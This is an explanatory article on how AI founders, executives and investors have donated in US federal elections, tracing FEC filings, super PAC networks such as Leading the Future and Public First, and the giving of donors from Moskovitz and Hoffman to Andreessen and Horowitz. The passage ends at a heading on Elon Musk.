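# Political donations by AI executives and investors in US federal elections

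## How federal political donations work and how they are traced

Founders, executives and investors of artificial intelligence (AI) companies are among the largest donors in US federal elections. From 2016, most of their money came as large personal donations, chiefly to Democrats. In 2024, several prominent investors turned to Donald Trump, and in the 2026 midterms, investors and companies financed rival political groups with a declared focus on AI. Much of the dispute between those groups is about preemption, in which a federal law would override state AI laws. A push in Congress to limit such state laws failed twice in 2025, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS (2026).

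Comparing a donor's donations with their public views on regulation requires examining each donation individually. Most of the evidence comes from reports that campaigns and political committees file with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that collects and publishes them.

### The routes open to a wealthy donor

Direct gifts to candidates have the tightest limits. In the 2025–26 election cycle, an individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election. The primary and the general election count separately, so the usual maximum is $7,000. Corporations may not give to federal candidates.

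Individuals can give more to parties than to candidates. The limit is $44,300 a year to a national party committee, plus $132,900 a year to each of its special accounts for costs such as headquarters and legal work. A joint fundraising committee accepts one large payment and divides it among a candidate, a national party and state parties, up to the limit for each. Since the Supreme Court decided *McCutcheon v. FEC* in 2014, there has been no limit on the combined total one person can give to candidates and parties, so a single payment can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

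Two court rulings in 2010 opened the way for unlimited donations to some political groups. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that corporations and unions may spend unlimited amounts on independent expenditures, meaning spending that calls for a candidate's election or defeat and is not coordinated with a campaign. Two months later, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that a group making only independent expenditures may accept donations of any size. *SpeechNow* thus created the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates, although *Citizens United*, which concerned spending rather than donations, usually gets the credit or blame.

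Nonprofits offer a fourth route. A "social welfare" organization, known as a 501(c)(4) after its section of the tax code, may do some political work and need not name its donors publicly, so its election-related spending is called dark money. Presidential inaugural committees, a fifth route, can take gifts of any size from people and companies but must report the donors. They raise their money after the vote, so it cannot affect the result. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group that wants tighter rules, criticizes Trump in its study *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) for dropping the customary limits on these gifts after the 2024 election, when AI companies were among the donors.

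On June 30, 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on how much parties could spend in coordination with their candidates, for instance on jointly planned advertisements. The limits had depended on the office and the voting-age population, and the Court overruled its 2001 decision upholding them. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court now accepts only one reason for restricting campaign money, which is to prevent corruption in the sense of donations exchanged for official acts. The Court thought that the caps on donations to candidates, disclosure, and the rule against earmarking a donation to a party for a particular candidate gave enough protection against such corruption.

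The Supreme Court's ruling changed how a party can use its money. The limits on what individuals may give to candidates and parties stayed the same, as the law firm Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) notes. A legal briefing published by Conventus Law predicts that joint fundraising committees will become more popular because of the ruling, and that super PACs and nonprofits will keep their appeal.

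### Following a gift through the records

The FEC's website has a database of individual contributions, searchable by name, employer, date and recipient. Committees must itemize donors who give more than $200 and enter the details themselves, so search results depend on how they write each name. Leading the Future is a super PAC network launched in August 2025 that favors light regulation and one national AI rulebook. Its first report, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists the AI company Perplexity as "Perplex AI Inc." and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as "A16Z Capital Management, LLC". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, each gave $12.5 million. Only his entry lists an employer, OpenAI, so a search by employer finds half of the couple's $25 million.

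The second step is to open the recipient committee's page and read all its receipts, to find donors that a name search missed and entries that count the same money twice. For example, Leading the Future reported $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz on August 22, 2025, and $12.5 million each from the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, on the same day, with the note "partnership attribution". The founders' entries assign the firm's $25 million to them as partners. The committee's gifts add up to its $50.1 million total only if that money is counted once.

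Third, committees can transfer money to one another. Leading the Future is the lead committee of an affiliated network, meaning a super PAC with linked committees and nonprofits, often one arm for each party. By June 4, 2026, it had reported no independent expenditures, according to the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) from Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI. Someone who looked only at the lead committee would conclude that it had stayed out of every race. But its disbursements show that it gave $5 million each to American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which backs Democrats, on December 15, 2025, and another $5 million each on February 24, 2026. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), published by the investigative outlet Bellingcat, found that each had received $20 million by early November.

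The last step is to match the affiliates with their reports of independent expenditures. A group that spends $10,000 or more on a race must report it within 48 hours. In the final 20 days before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Each report lists the candidate, the amount, the firm paid, and whether the money supported or opposed the candidate. Because a super PAC pools the money it receives, the records can show that a donor financed a network that attacked a candidate, but not that the donor's money paid for a particular advertisement.

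The nonprofit OpenSecrets reconciles variant spellings in FEC data, groups donations by donor, employer and industry, and publishes totals for each employer. A company's total consists largely of gifts from people who work there, and an engineer's $500 donation to a House candidate is not evidence of company policy. OpenSecrets assigns industry codes based on a donor's employer or occupation, but the codes have no clean category for AI. Venture capitalists are classified under finance, chipmakers under electronics, and Google's AI researchers under the same heading as the rest of Google.

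Any total for "AI money" therefore depends on which donors are included and who each donation is attributed to. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counts $50.1 million to Leading the Future as corporate spending. That figure matches the $50 million that Andreessen Horowitz had given by the spring of 2026 plus $100,000 from Perplexity. Transformer's tracker credits the same $50 million to Andreessen and Horowitz as individuals, and both readings have a basis in the filings.

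### A worked example: $125 million or $50.8 million

In January 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and held $70 million in cash. When the filings came out on January 30, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the sum at $50.8 million. The lead committee itself reported $50.3 million, including about $0.2 million in bank interest, although the $50.8 million figure circulates as its own total. Adding the outside gifts to its two affiliates, which NOTUS took from their filings, brings the total much closer to $50.8 million.

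| August 15 to December 31, 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gifts to Leading the Future | $50.10 million |
| Investor Ron Conway's gift to Think Big | $0.50 million |
| Lonsdale Enterprises' gift to American Mission | $0.25 million |
| New money in the three super PACs' filings | $50.85 million |
| Total announced for the whole network | $125 million |
| Difference | about $74 million |

The $5 million that each affiliate received from the lead committee stays out of the sum, since it is already in the first line.

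Some of the missing $74 million may have gone directly to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, or to affiliates that do not report to the FEC, and some may have been pledges. The three super PACs together held $49.6 million at the end of the year, so if the network held $70 million, as it announced, about $20 million was in groups outside the FEC's records. The other $55 million of the $125 million the network said it had raised had been spent or had not yet arrived. The super PACs had paid out only about $1.5 million of it, so either the nonprofit side spent more than $50 million in under five months or, as seems more likely, a large part of the $125 million had not arrived.

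A later announcement also suggests that the $125 million included money the network had not yet received. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that in April the network put its total to date at more than $140 million, while the lead committee reported $25 million in new gifts for the first quarter, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. If the network had already received the full $125 million, the new total should have been at least $150 million. Unless "more than $140 million" greatly understated the total, the network had already counted some of the new money the year before.

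The rest has not appeared in the super PACs' reports. In early December 2026, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in an independent tracker of political money, still listed the lead committee at $75.1 million for the cycle. Its combined figure of $80.8 million appears to count a $5 million transfer to Think Big twice. The filings therefore confirm about $51 million for 2025 and about $76 million for the cycle. The network itself is the only source for any amount above that.

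Another $125 million figure probably matches only because some donations were counted twice. In a complaint to the FEC dated May 5, Campaign Legal Center (2026) wrote that a few investors had spent over $125 million on the network. Its list of donors gives $25 million for Andreessen, $25 million for Horowitz and $50 million for their firm, which counts the same $50 million twice. Counted once, the donations on the list total $75.1 million. The same mistake would explain Koltai's article, which cites FEC filings for $125 million from the Brockmans, the firm and its founders. Campaign Legal Center's September study puts the AI industry's giving ahead of the midterms at over $180 million, which may include the same error.

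### What stays out of the records

The largest gap in disclosure is that nonprofits generally don't have to name their donors publicly. A nonprofit can run advertisements that praise or criticize a candidate's record on AI, and if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it generally has to disclose little more than its total income, in an annual tax return. Broadcast advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election do have to be reported to the FEC. A nonprofit can also give to super PACs, whose filings then name the nonprofit but not its donors. Public First, the rival network that favors stronger AI safeguards, works this way. By Koltai's count, its nonprofit, Public First Action, had given $15.4 million to the network's Democratic super PAC and $7.9 million to its Republican one. The AI company Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million, which is publicly known because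 Anthropic announced it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticizes the arrangement and notes that Leading the Future's super PAC at least names its main backers.

Reporting deadlines can keep voters from learning who funded a super PAC until after an election. In a year without a general election, many committees file only twice, so Andreessen Horowitz's August 2025 donation did not appear in FEC records until January 30, 2026. The delay is shorter close to an election but matters more. A super PAC that received a donation after October 14, 2026 could wait until December 3, a month after the vote, to name the donor. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes how Lead Left, a super PAC outside the AI networks, timed its activity so that its donors stayed unknown until after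 the primaries it spent money on. The center concedes that this is legal.

Payments through intermediary firms also hide who received the money. Campaign Legal Center's complaint concerns two limited liability companies, Lantern Production Consultants and Summit Ridge Media Group. Both were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, with mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Think Big had paid $6.5 million, 97% of its spending, to Lantern, and American Mission had paid $4.2 million, about 95% of its spending, to Summit Ridge. The payments covered polling, research, direct mail, text messages, television advertisements and several kinds of consulting, an odd range for firms a few months old. Neither firm had a website, and the complainants found no clients for either outside the Leading the Future network.

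The sums had grown by late October, when Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, that the network had routed more than $30 million through the two firms. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of that analysis, lists $21.3 million through Lantern and $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, which would total nearly $39 million.

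Federal law requires a committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. It is less clear whether the committee must also name the subcontractors of a firm it hires. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC said the campaign did not have to name them if the firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center alleges that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail that test and exist to conceal the real vendors. The group has no direct evidence of who runs them and bases its argument on the dates, the addresses and the apparent lack of other clients.

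Three FEC commissioners read the rule more narrowly in 2022, when they voted to dismiss a similar complaint about a pro-Trump committee. They held that a committee must name a subcontractor only when the firm in between is a mere conduit. On that reading, the case would depend on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge did any work of their own, which the filings do not show. The practice predates the AI industry's interest in elections. Mitt Romney's 2012 campaign paid vendors through similar companies, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Is pro-Bush super PAC obscuring spending*. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions, though it had earlier told Wired that its methods were legal.

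The FEC has not ruled, because it needs four commissioners to act on a complaint and has had fewer since the spring of 2025. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported on December 7, 2026 that more than 300 enforcement cases were waiting and that the Senate was due to vote that evening on two nominees who would restore the quorum. The agency's staff kept publishing the reports throughout the lapse.

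## Donors who gave mainly to Democrats: Moskovitz and Tuna, Hoffman, Schmidt and Bankman-Fried

Before 2025, the largest Democratic donors with money in AI gave mostly to help Democrats win the presidency, and several mainly wanted to defeat Donald Trump. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt all financed groups working toward that goal. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also spent heavily in congressional primaries, where his stated aim was to prevent pandemics. His largest outlay went to a candidate who had worked on AI policy, so that race is the best test of whether an interest in AI motivated any of these donations.

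The available totals cover different periods, some of which overlap, so adding them up would count some gifts twice.

| Donor | Period | Political donations |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | 2015–16 cycle | over $24 million |
| Moskovitz | 2020 election | about $24 million |
| Moskovitz | four years to September 2024 | over $55 million |
| Hoffman | 2017–18 cycle | over $9.9 million |
| Hoffman | 2019–20 cycle | over $8 million |
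| Hoffman | four years to September 2024 | over $55 million |
| Hoffman | 2016 to June 2026 | about $87 million |
| Schmidt | 2020 election | about $6 million |
| Bankman-Fried | 2021–22 cycle | nearly $40 million |

### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana. Until 2016 he had made only one federal donation, $5,200 to a Democratic House candidate in 2013, according to PBS. In September 2016 he and Tuna pledged $20 million to help Hillary Clinton and other Democrats. HuffPost lists $5 million for each of two super PACs, For Our Future and the League of Conservation Voters Victory Fund, and limited sums for Clinton's campaign, the party and activist groups. Inside Philanthropy's *Nine Wealthy Donors Who Were Major Players in the Most Expensive Election* (2020) puts the couple's total for the cycle at over $24 million. Figures for the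 two on InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, add up to $26.4 million, perhaps because it counts more kinds of political gift.

Moskovitz gave his reasons in an essay titled "Compelled to Act". He called Trump's appeal to Americans who felt left behind "quite possibly a deliberate con". AFP's *Facebook co-founder gives $20mn to Clinton, Democrats* (2016) reported that he also objected to Republican positions on immigration and hoped the money would show the party that a campaign built on fear would provoke opposition. AI was not among the reasons reported at the time. International Business Times quotes the couple as having "reservations about anyone using large amounts of money to influence elections".

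They kept giving despite their reservations. Gulf News put Moskovitz's 2020 total at $24 million, and The Markup (2020) found that more than $20 million of his money went to Future Forward, a super PAC supporting Joe Biden. Fortune (2024), using FEC data to September 20, 2024, counted over $55 million in donations to Democrats in four years. Even if those four years include all of his 2020 donations, more than $31 million came afterward.

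Moskovitz has given far more to Future Forward, which supported Kamala Harris in 2024, than to any other group. LittleSis, a database of ties among wealthy and powerful people, lists $46.9 million in donations from him to Future Forward and $6 million to the next largest recipient, Priorities USA Action. He and Michael Bloomberg were the only solidly Democratic donors among the ten largest of the 2024 cycle, according to OpenSecrets' ranking as summarized in Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election*.

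The couple's main grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), has funded AI safety research and policy work for about a decade. Its grants include $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Charitable grants cannot legally pay for a candidate's campaign and do not appear in FEC records, but Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy's money helped pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices.

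Moskovitz also has a financial stake in AI, having invested in Anthropic in 2021. In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not endorse any particular law.

### Reid Hoffman

Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has closer ties to the AI industry. He joined the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, in 2017, co-founded the AI company Inflection in 2022 and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'*, describes him as an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Dina (2026), in *Reid Hoffman joins Mosaic Ventures as an advisory partner*, he joined Mosaic in September 2026 as an advisory partner to help European AI founders find capital and talent.

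Hoffman's political giving grew after Trump's first victory. InfluenceWatch counts about $2 million before 2017. Ballotpedia's *Reid Hoffman*, citing FEC records, puts his contributions at over $9.9 million for the 2018 cycle and over $8 million for 2020. InfluenceWatch also reports that he pledged $100 million to oppose Trump and the Republicans in the 2020 cycle. The FEC total may be much lower because he fell short of the pledge, or because much of the money went to nonprofits and companies whose funding the FEC does not track. He did fund such organizations, including American Engagement Technologies, which supported a firm that Facebook accused of deceptive activity during Alabama's 2017 Senate election. He apologized for the funding in 2018 and said he had not known about the activity.

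Business Insider's *Reid Hoffman says his political activism is guided by 'Spider-Man ethics'* reports that Hoffman explained his giving by the comic-book rule that power brings responsibility, treating money as a form of power. His choice of recipients suggests a narrower aim of defeating Trump and electing Democrats. LittleSis lists $10.25 million to Future Forward, $6.1 million to the Republican Accountability PAC (a group of Republicans opposed to Trump) and $3.75 million to House Majority PAC (which works to elect House Democrats). Washington Examiner's *Reid Hoffman revealed as top donor of ‘GOP women’ PAC boosting Harris* reported that in 2024 he also gave $518,000 of the $644,000 that Women4Us, a super PAC of Republican women for Harris, had raised since July 1.

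Hoffman's business interests and his politics overlapped most in the 2024 dispute over Lina Khan. Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, and had brought aggressive cases against large technology companies. In July 2024, days after Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, Hoffman told CNN that he hoped Harris would replace Khan. His remarks angered Democrats who saw a donor trying to pick a regulator, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *First Trump, now Harris*, noted that he had by then offended both parties.

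Hoffman had an AI-related interest in the matter. In January 2024, the FTC opened an inquiry into investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic. In June, The Wall Street Journal reported that the agency was also investigating whether Microsoft had arranged its deal with Inflection, Hoffman's own company, to avoid a merger review.

It is harder to argue that Hoffman gave in order to remove Khan. The Washington Examiner dates his gifts to Future Forward, $10 million in all, to March, April and June 2024, when the super PAC was still working to re-elect Biden, who had appointed her. Harris made no public promise to replace Khan. The episode is evidence that Hoffman was willing to press a candidate he supported on a matter that affected his companies, but it does not explain why he supported the candidate.

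Hoffman favors light regulation of AI. In *Superagency* (2025), written with Greg Beato, he argues for releasing AI to the public in steps and correcting problems as they appear, rather than requiring developers to prove safety in advance. He does not reject every restraint. Inflection was one of seven companies that accepted the Biden administration's voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, and in October 2025 he publicly defended Anthropic, which supports stronger rules, as one of the "good guys". He also thinks Democrats mishandled the industry. In a podcast interview quoted in *One of Silicon Valley’s most prominent Democrats* (Lichtenberg, 2025), he said they "really did alienate a section of Silicon Valley" in the 2024 cycle.

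That complaint did not reduce his giving. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported on July 16 that he had given $10 million in June to Lone Star Rising, the main super PAC supporting James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. With the $1.5 million he gave in January and February, his gifts made up more than half of what the committee took in during the first half of the year. Lone Star Rising PAC's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows that it had received $30.9 million for the year by September 30, so his gifts up to June made up 37% of that total.

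The Tribune counted roughly $77 million from Hoffman between 2016 and the start of that quarter, and the June donation brings the total to about $87 million. Talarico was running on a promise to ban super PACs, and his critics called the Texas support hypocritical. He answered that he would not "unilaterally disarm". The controversy had nothing to do with AI. Hoffman's spending also ran against the trend among the largest donors. The Brennan Center for Justice found in *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026) that the 40 largest midterm donors have shifted toward Republicans since *Citizens United*.

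### Eric Schmidt

Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, is a much smaller donor. Gulf News reports that he gave $6 million in 2020 and was among the top three contributors to Future Forward, along with Moskovitz. His FEC total is the lowest in this group, but most of his influence on AI policy came through other channels.

Schmidt chaired the Defense Department's Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020. He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission urged the government to raise spending on non-defense AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. Congress wrote a number of the commission's proposals into defense legislation. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he led the commission.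 He became one of Anthropic's first investors in 2021, shortly after the commission published its final report.

Politico reported in March 2022 that Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid the salaries of two employees of the White House science office. During the 2016 campaign, Schmidt backed The Groundwork, a technology company that worked for Clinton. Her campaign's filings list the company as a vendor, and a search for Schmidt's donations would not find it.

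On NBC in May 2023, Schmidt argued that nobody in government yet had the expertise to write good rules for AI, and that the industry should first agree on limits around which the government could later build regulation. An appointed adviser could put that view directly to the officials concerned, whatever he gave to campaigns. Other donors could gain the same access to officials. Hoffman, for example, later joined the Defense Innovation Board under Bloomberg's chairmanship.

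### Sam Bankman-Fried and the Flynn campaign

Bankman-Fried quickly became a major donor. In 2020, FTX, Alameda Research (his trading firm) and their associates gave over $11 million to support Biden, according to OpenSecrets figures in The Washington Times (2022). Fortune (2022), also citing OpenSecrets, reported that he gave nearly $40 million to Democrats in the 2022 cycle, second only to George Soros. About $27 million of that went to Protect Our Future, a super PAC launched in January 2022, which raised $28 million in all.

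Protect Our Future's stated purpose was to elect candidates who would work to prevent pandemics. It considered endorsements by Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group run by Bankman-Fried's brother Gabriel. Both brothers belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find ways to do the most good per dollar and ranks engineered pandemics and advanced AI among the gravest dangers.

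The committee spent the most on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th congressional district. According to Willamette Week (2022), Flynn grew up in the state, studied law at Yale and worked in AI and disaster relief. His AI work was on policy, at research centers in Oxford and at Georgetown University. OPB (2022) found that the committee had spent $5.8 million on him by April 6, and that by late April no other congressional candidate in the country had attracted half as much outside spending.

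Opponents attacked the money from the start. "A tax-dodging billionaire in the Bahamas has no place in Oregon politics," a rival's campaign manager told Monahan (2022) in February. Flynn's manager replied that Flynn had never met or spoken to Bankman-Fried. The complaints grew louder when House Majority PAC, which normally supports Democrats against Republicans, backed Flynn in the Democratic primary. Its spokesman told HuffPost that backing Flynn was a step toward a Democratic majority. On May 23, six days after the vote, Willamette Week (2022) reported that filings showed the group had begun spending on Flynn only after Bankman-Fried gave it $6 million.

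In the last days of the primary, Protect Our Future began spending against Flynn's leading opponent, state representative Andrea Salinas. Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire’s Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days* (2022) found that the $813,000 reported by May 13 was the committee's first spending against any candidate. A second super PAC, Justice Unites Us, had spent $846,000 for Flynn. It had presented itself as a group supporting Asian Americans in politics, and voters learned only after the primary that its money had come from Protect Our Future, according to Willamette Week (2022).

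Published figures for spending on the race range from $10 million to over $11 million because some leave out money spent attacking Salinas and most leave out the second super PAC.

| Spending in the Democratic primary, Oregon's 6th district, 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Protect Our Future, for Flynn | $10.45 million |
| Protect Our Future, against Salinas | $0.94 million |
| Justice Unites Us, for Flynn, with Protect Our Future's money | $0.85 million |
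| Total | $12.24 million |

An OpenSecrets researcher said Protect Our Future had spent several times the previous record for one group in a single House primary, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried learns crypto donations don’t always win elections*. Salinas won the nine-candidate race with just over 36% of the vote. Flynn came second with about 18%, or some 13,000 votes, so Bankman-Fried's network spent more than $900 for each vote he received.

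The money probably did make Flynn known, since a newcomer with few local connections finished ahead of seven other candidates. But he still lost, and the spending gave his rivals an issue they would not otherwise have had. A single contest cannot show how many votes the backlash cost him, because his inexperience and Salinas's record in the legislature would have counted against him anyway. His loss does not show that such spending generally fails. Protect Our Future also put about $2 million behind Representative Lucy McBath of Georgia, who won her primary a week later, although she might have won without the money.

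### Stolen money and straw donors

FTX went bankrupt on November 11, 2022. Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried that December and accused him of causing tens of millions of dollars in illegal contributions to both parties, Roll Call (2022) reported. An August 2023 indictment alleged that he had used more than $100 million of customers' deposits for political donations. Some of the donations were made through straw donors, who give someone else's money in their own names. Two FTX executives, Nishad Singh, who gave to Democrats, and Ryan Salame, who gave to Republicans, pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful contributions.

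A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. Prosecutors had dropped the campaign finance charge because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him on it, but at trial they presented the donations as one use of the stolen money.

Some politicians promised to give the money to charity, including Senators Dick Durbin ($2,900) and Kirsten Gillibrand ($16,600). FTX's new management then warned that recipients who gave the money to charity could still have to repay the company's creditors, according to Willamette Week (2023).

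Bankman-Fried may not have given mainly to Democrats. In a November 2022 interview, he said he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats, through groups that did not disclose the Republican donations. If so, the $40 million on record, which went mainly to Democrats, is only about half of what he gave.

### AI as a motive before 2025

Bankman-Fried's support for Flynn is the gift most likely to have been made because of AI. Bankman-Fried cared about AI. His philanthropic Future Fund, launched in February 2022, listed it first among its areas of interest, and FTX's roughly $500 million investment in Anthropic became public less than three weeks before the Oregon primary. But Flynn's campaign told Willamette Week that Flynn's interest in disaster relief may have attracted Bankman-Fried, and Flynn called pandemic prevention his first priority. Flynn's AI career may have made him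 more attractive to effective altruists, but neither side gave it as the reason for the support.

Cryptocurrency better explains many of the smaller gifts. The New Republic's *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried’s Long, Long, Long Money Trail* counted 17 senators and Senate candidates who received money from Bankman-Fried, many of them on committees concerned with finance or business. FTX's executives and staff also gave $17,000 to Debbie Stabenow, who chaired the Senate Agriculture Committee. She had introduced a bill to regulate digital currencies, which FTX supported and in which Bankman-Fried had a direct commercial interest.

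The other donors' choices are hard to connect to AI policy. Moskovitz publicly worried about extinction from AI, while Hoffman warned against holding the technology back, yet in 2024 both made Future Forward one of their largest recipients. Schmidt, who wanted companies to take the lead on rules, had joined Moskovitz in funding the super PAC in 2020. Moskovitz and Hoffman can hardly both have chosen it for its position on AI, since they disagree on the subject. The stakes both men came to hold in Anthropic do not explain the pattern either, because Moskovitz began donating five years before the company existed.

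Until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, AI policy also gave donors little basis for choosing whom to support, because few members of Congress had a position on it. By 2024 the parties had begun to differ. Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and the Republican platform promised to repeal it. Moskovitz may have taken that into account when he gave to Future Forward in 2024, but he had spent similar sums against Trump in 2016 and 2020, before the order existed.

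A donor who gives to stop one candidate can still get a hearing from the opponent and use it to talk about AI. The clearest sign of this before 2025 is Hoffman's remarks about Khan, which concerned who should run a regulator rather than what an AI law should contain. By contrast, Campaign Legal Center describes the industry's donations before the 2026 midterms as an open effort to elect candidates who would advance the donors' preferred AI policies.

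## The move toward Republicans in 2024: Thiel, Andreessen, Horowitz and Musk

Until 2024, Peter Thiel was Trump's most prominent supporter among technology investors. That year Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Elon Musk also backed Trump, although all three had supported Democrats in earlier elections. Andreessen and Horowitz opposed new rules for AI developers, while Musk had been asking for such rules for years.

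### Peter Thiel

Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software to governments and companies. He was also an early backer of OpenAI. He spoke for Trump at the Republican convention in July 2016. That October, when Trump seemed likely to lose, Thiel pledged $1.25 million to support him (Morris, 2016, *Peter Thiel Pledges $1.25 Million to Support Donald Trump*).

Thiel gave far more in the 2022 cycle, $35.4 million according to OpenSecrets figures in Fortune (2023). Most of it went to super PACs supporting two Senate candidates who had worked for him. About $15 million supported J.D. Vance in Ohio, paying for much of his first campaign. At least as much supported Blake Masters in Arizona, starting with the payment described in The Verge's *Peter Thiel is spending $10 million*. Masters lost, but Vance won and became Trump's running mate two years later, then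 vice president.

Thiel sat out the 2024 cycle. A source had told Reuters in 2023 that he disliked the Republican Party's focus on cultural issues such as abortion. He returned to federal giving in February 2026 with $1.5 million for Club for Growth Action, a super PAC that opposes high taxes and regulation (Bloomberg Government, *Billionaires Thiel and Uihlein Pump Millions Into Republican PAC*, 2026). He had recently given $3 million to fight a proposed wealth tax in California (Lichtenberg, *Peter Thiel makes his biggest donation in years*, 2026).

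Thiel worries that fear of AI could lead to an oppressive world government. In a 2025 interview quoted in Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, he said people's default answer to existential risks is "one-world governance". If a dangerous technology can appear anywhere, rules against it must apply everywhere, and enforcing them would take an authority able to watch and punish everyone. Thiel uses the biblical Antichrist as a name for the ruler who might gain such power by promising safety. According to Fortune (2026), this turns a policy disagreement with AI safety researchers into a cosmic one.

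Thiel's donations fit a general dislike of regulation, but none has a clear link to AI. His 2022 donations came before ChatGPT's release and backed candidates who had worked for him.

### Andreessen, Horowitz and the "Little Tech Agenda"

Andreessen and Horowitz's venture capital firm has large holdings in AI and cryptocurrency. Horowitz had given mostly to Democrats. Andreessen supported Mitt Romney in 2012 and Hillary Clinton in 2016. In December 2023, Horowitz announced that the firm would support or oppose candidates of either party based only on their attitude to technology.

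On July 5, 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz published "The Little Tech Agenda", titled after their name for startups. They argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to startups, partly because large firms can afford to comply with rules that small ones cannot. On July 16, they endorsed Trump on their podcast. Each then gave $2.5 million to Right for America, a super PAC supporting him. Horowitz partly reversed course in October, telling employees that he and his wife would make a significant donation to groups supporting Kamala Harris, a longtime friend.

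Their complaints covered taxes, cryptocurrency and AI. The Biden administration had proposed a 25% minimum tax on households worth more than $100 million that would have counted unrealized gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold, as income. A founder could have owed tax on shares before selling them. Andreessen called this plan the final straw. It would have affected AI investors in the same way as other wealthy shareholders.

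Of these complaints, the one about cryptocurrency drew the most donations. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had sued several crypto companies for selling unregistered securities. One of them was Coinbase, in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested. The firm gave more than $40 million to the crypto super PAC Fairshake before the 2024 election, at least eight times what its founders gave to Right for America.

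On AI, Andreessen and Horowitz objected to Biden's October 2023 executive order. Its main binding rule required developers to report safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Hardly any startup worked at that scale in 2024, so the rule initially affected mainly large companies. Andreessen and Horowitz feared that further regulation might follow, and their firm was fighting a California AI bill that summer.

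Andreessen's explanation for endorsing Trump changed after the election. In July 2024 he said the tax plan was the deciding factor. In December he said that May meetings with Biden officials about AI had convinced him and Horowitz to endorse Trump. AI was clearly among their reasons, but his statements conflict on whether it was the main one.

### Fairshake's method

Fairshake and its two affiliates, one for each party, reward candidates who support the laws the crypto industry wants and attack some who do not. In 2024 the network spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running in California's Senate primary, and about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who chaired the banking committee. It also spent about $10 million each supporting two Democratic Senate candidates, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego. Its advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency.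 Porter and Brown lost, and Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat.

The attacks can influence politicians the network never targets, because a member of Congress who sees a colleague lose may decide that opposing the industry is too risky. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that small gifts to likely winners reward loyalty and inflate the network's success rate, which Fairshake put at 91% for 2024.

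White's figures for 2026 support that criticism. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to backing candidates who lost. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. By then the largest donors to Leading the Future, including Andreessen and Horowitz, had already copied the method for AI.

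### Elon Musk in 2024

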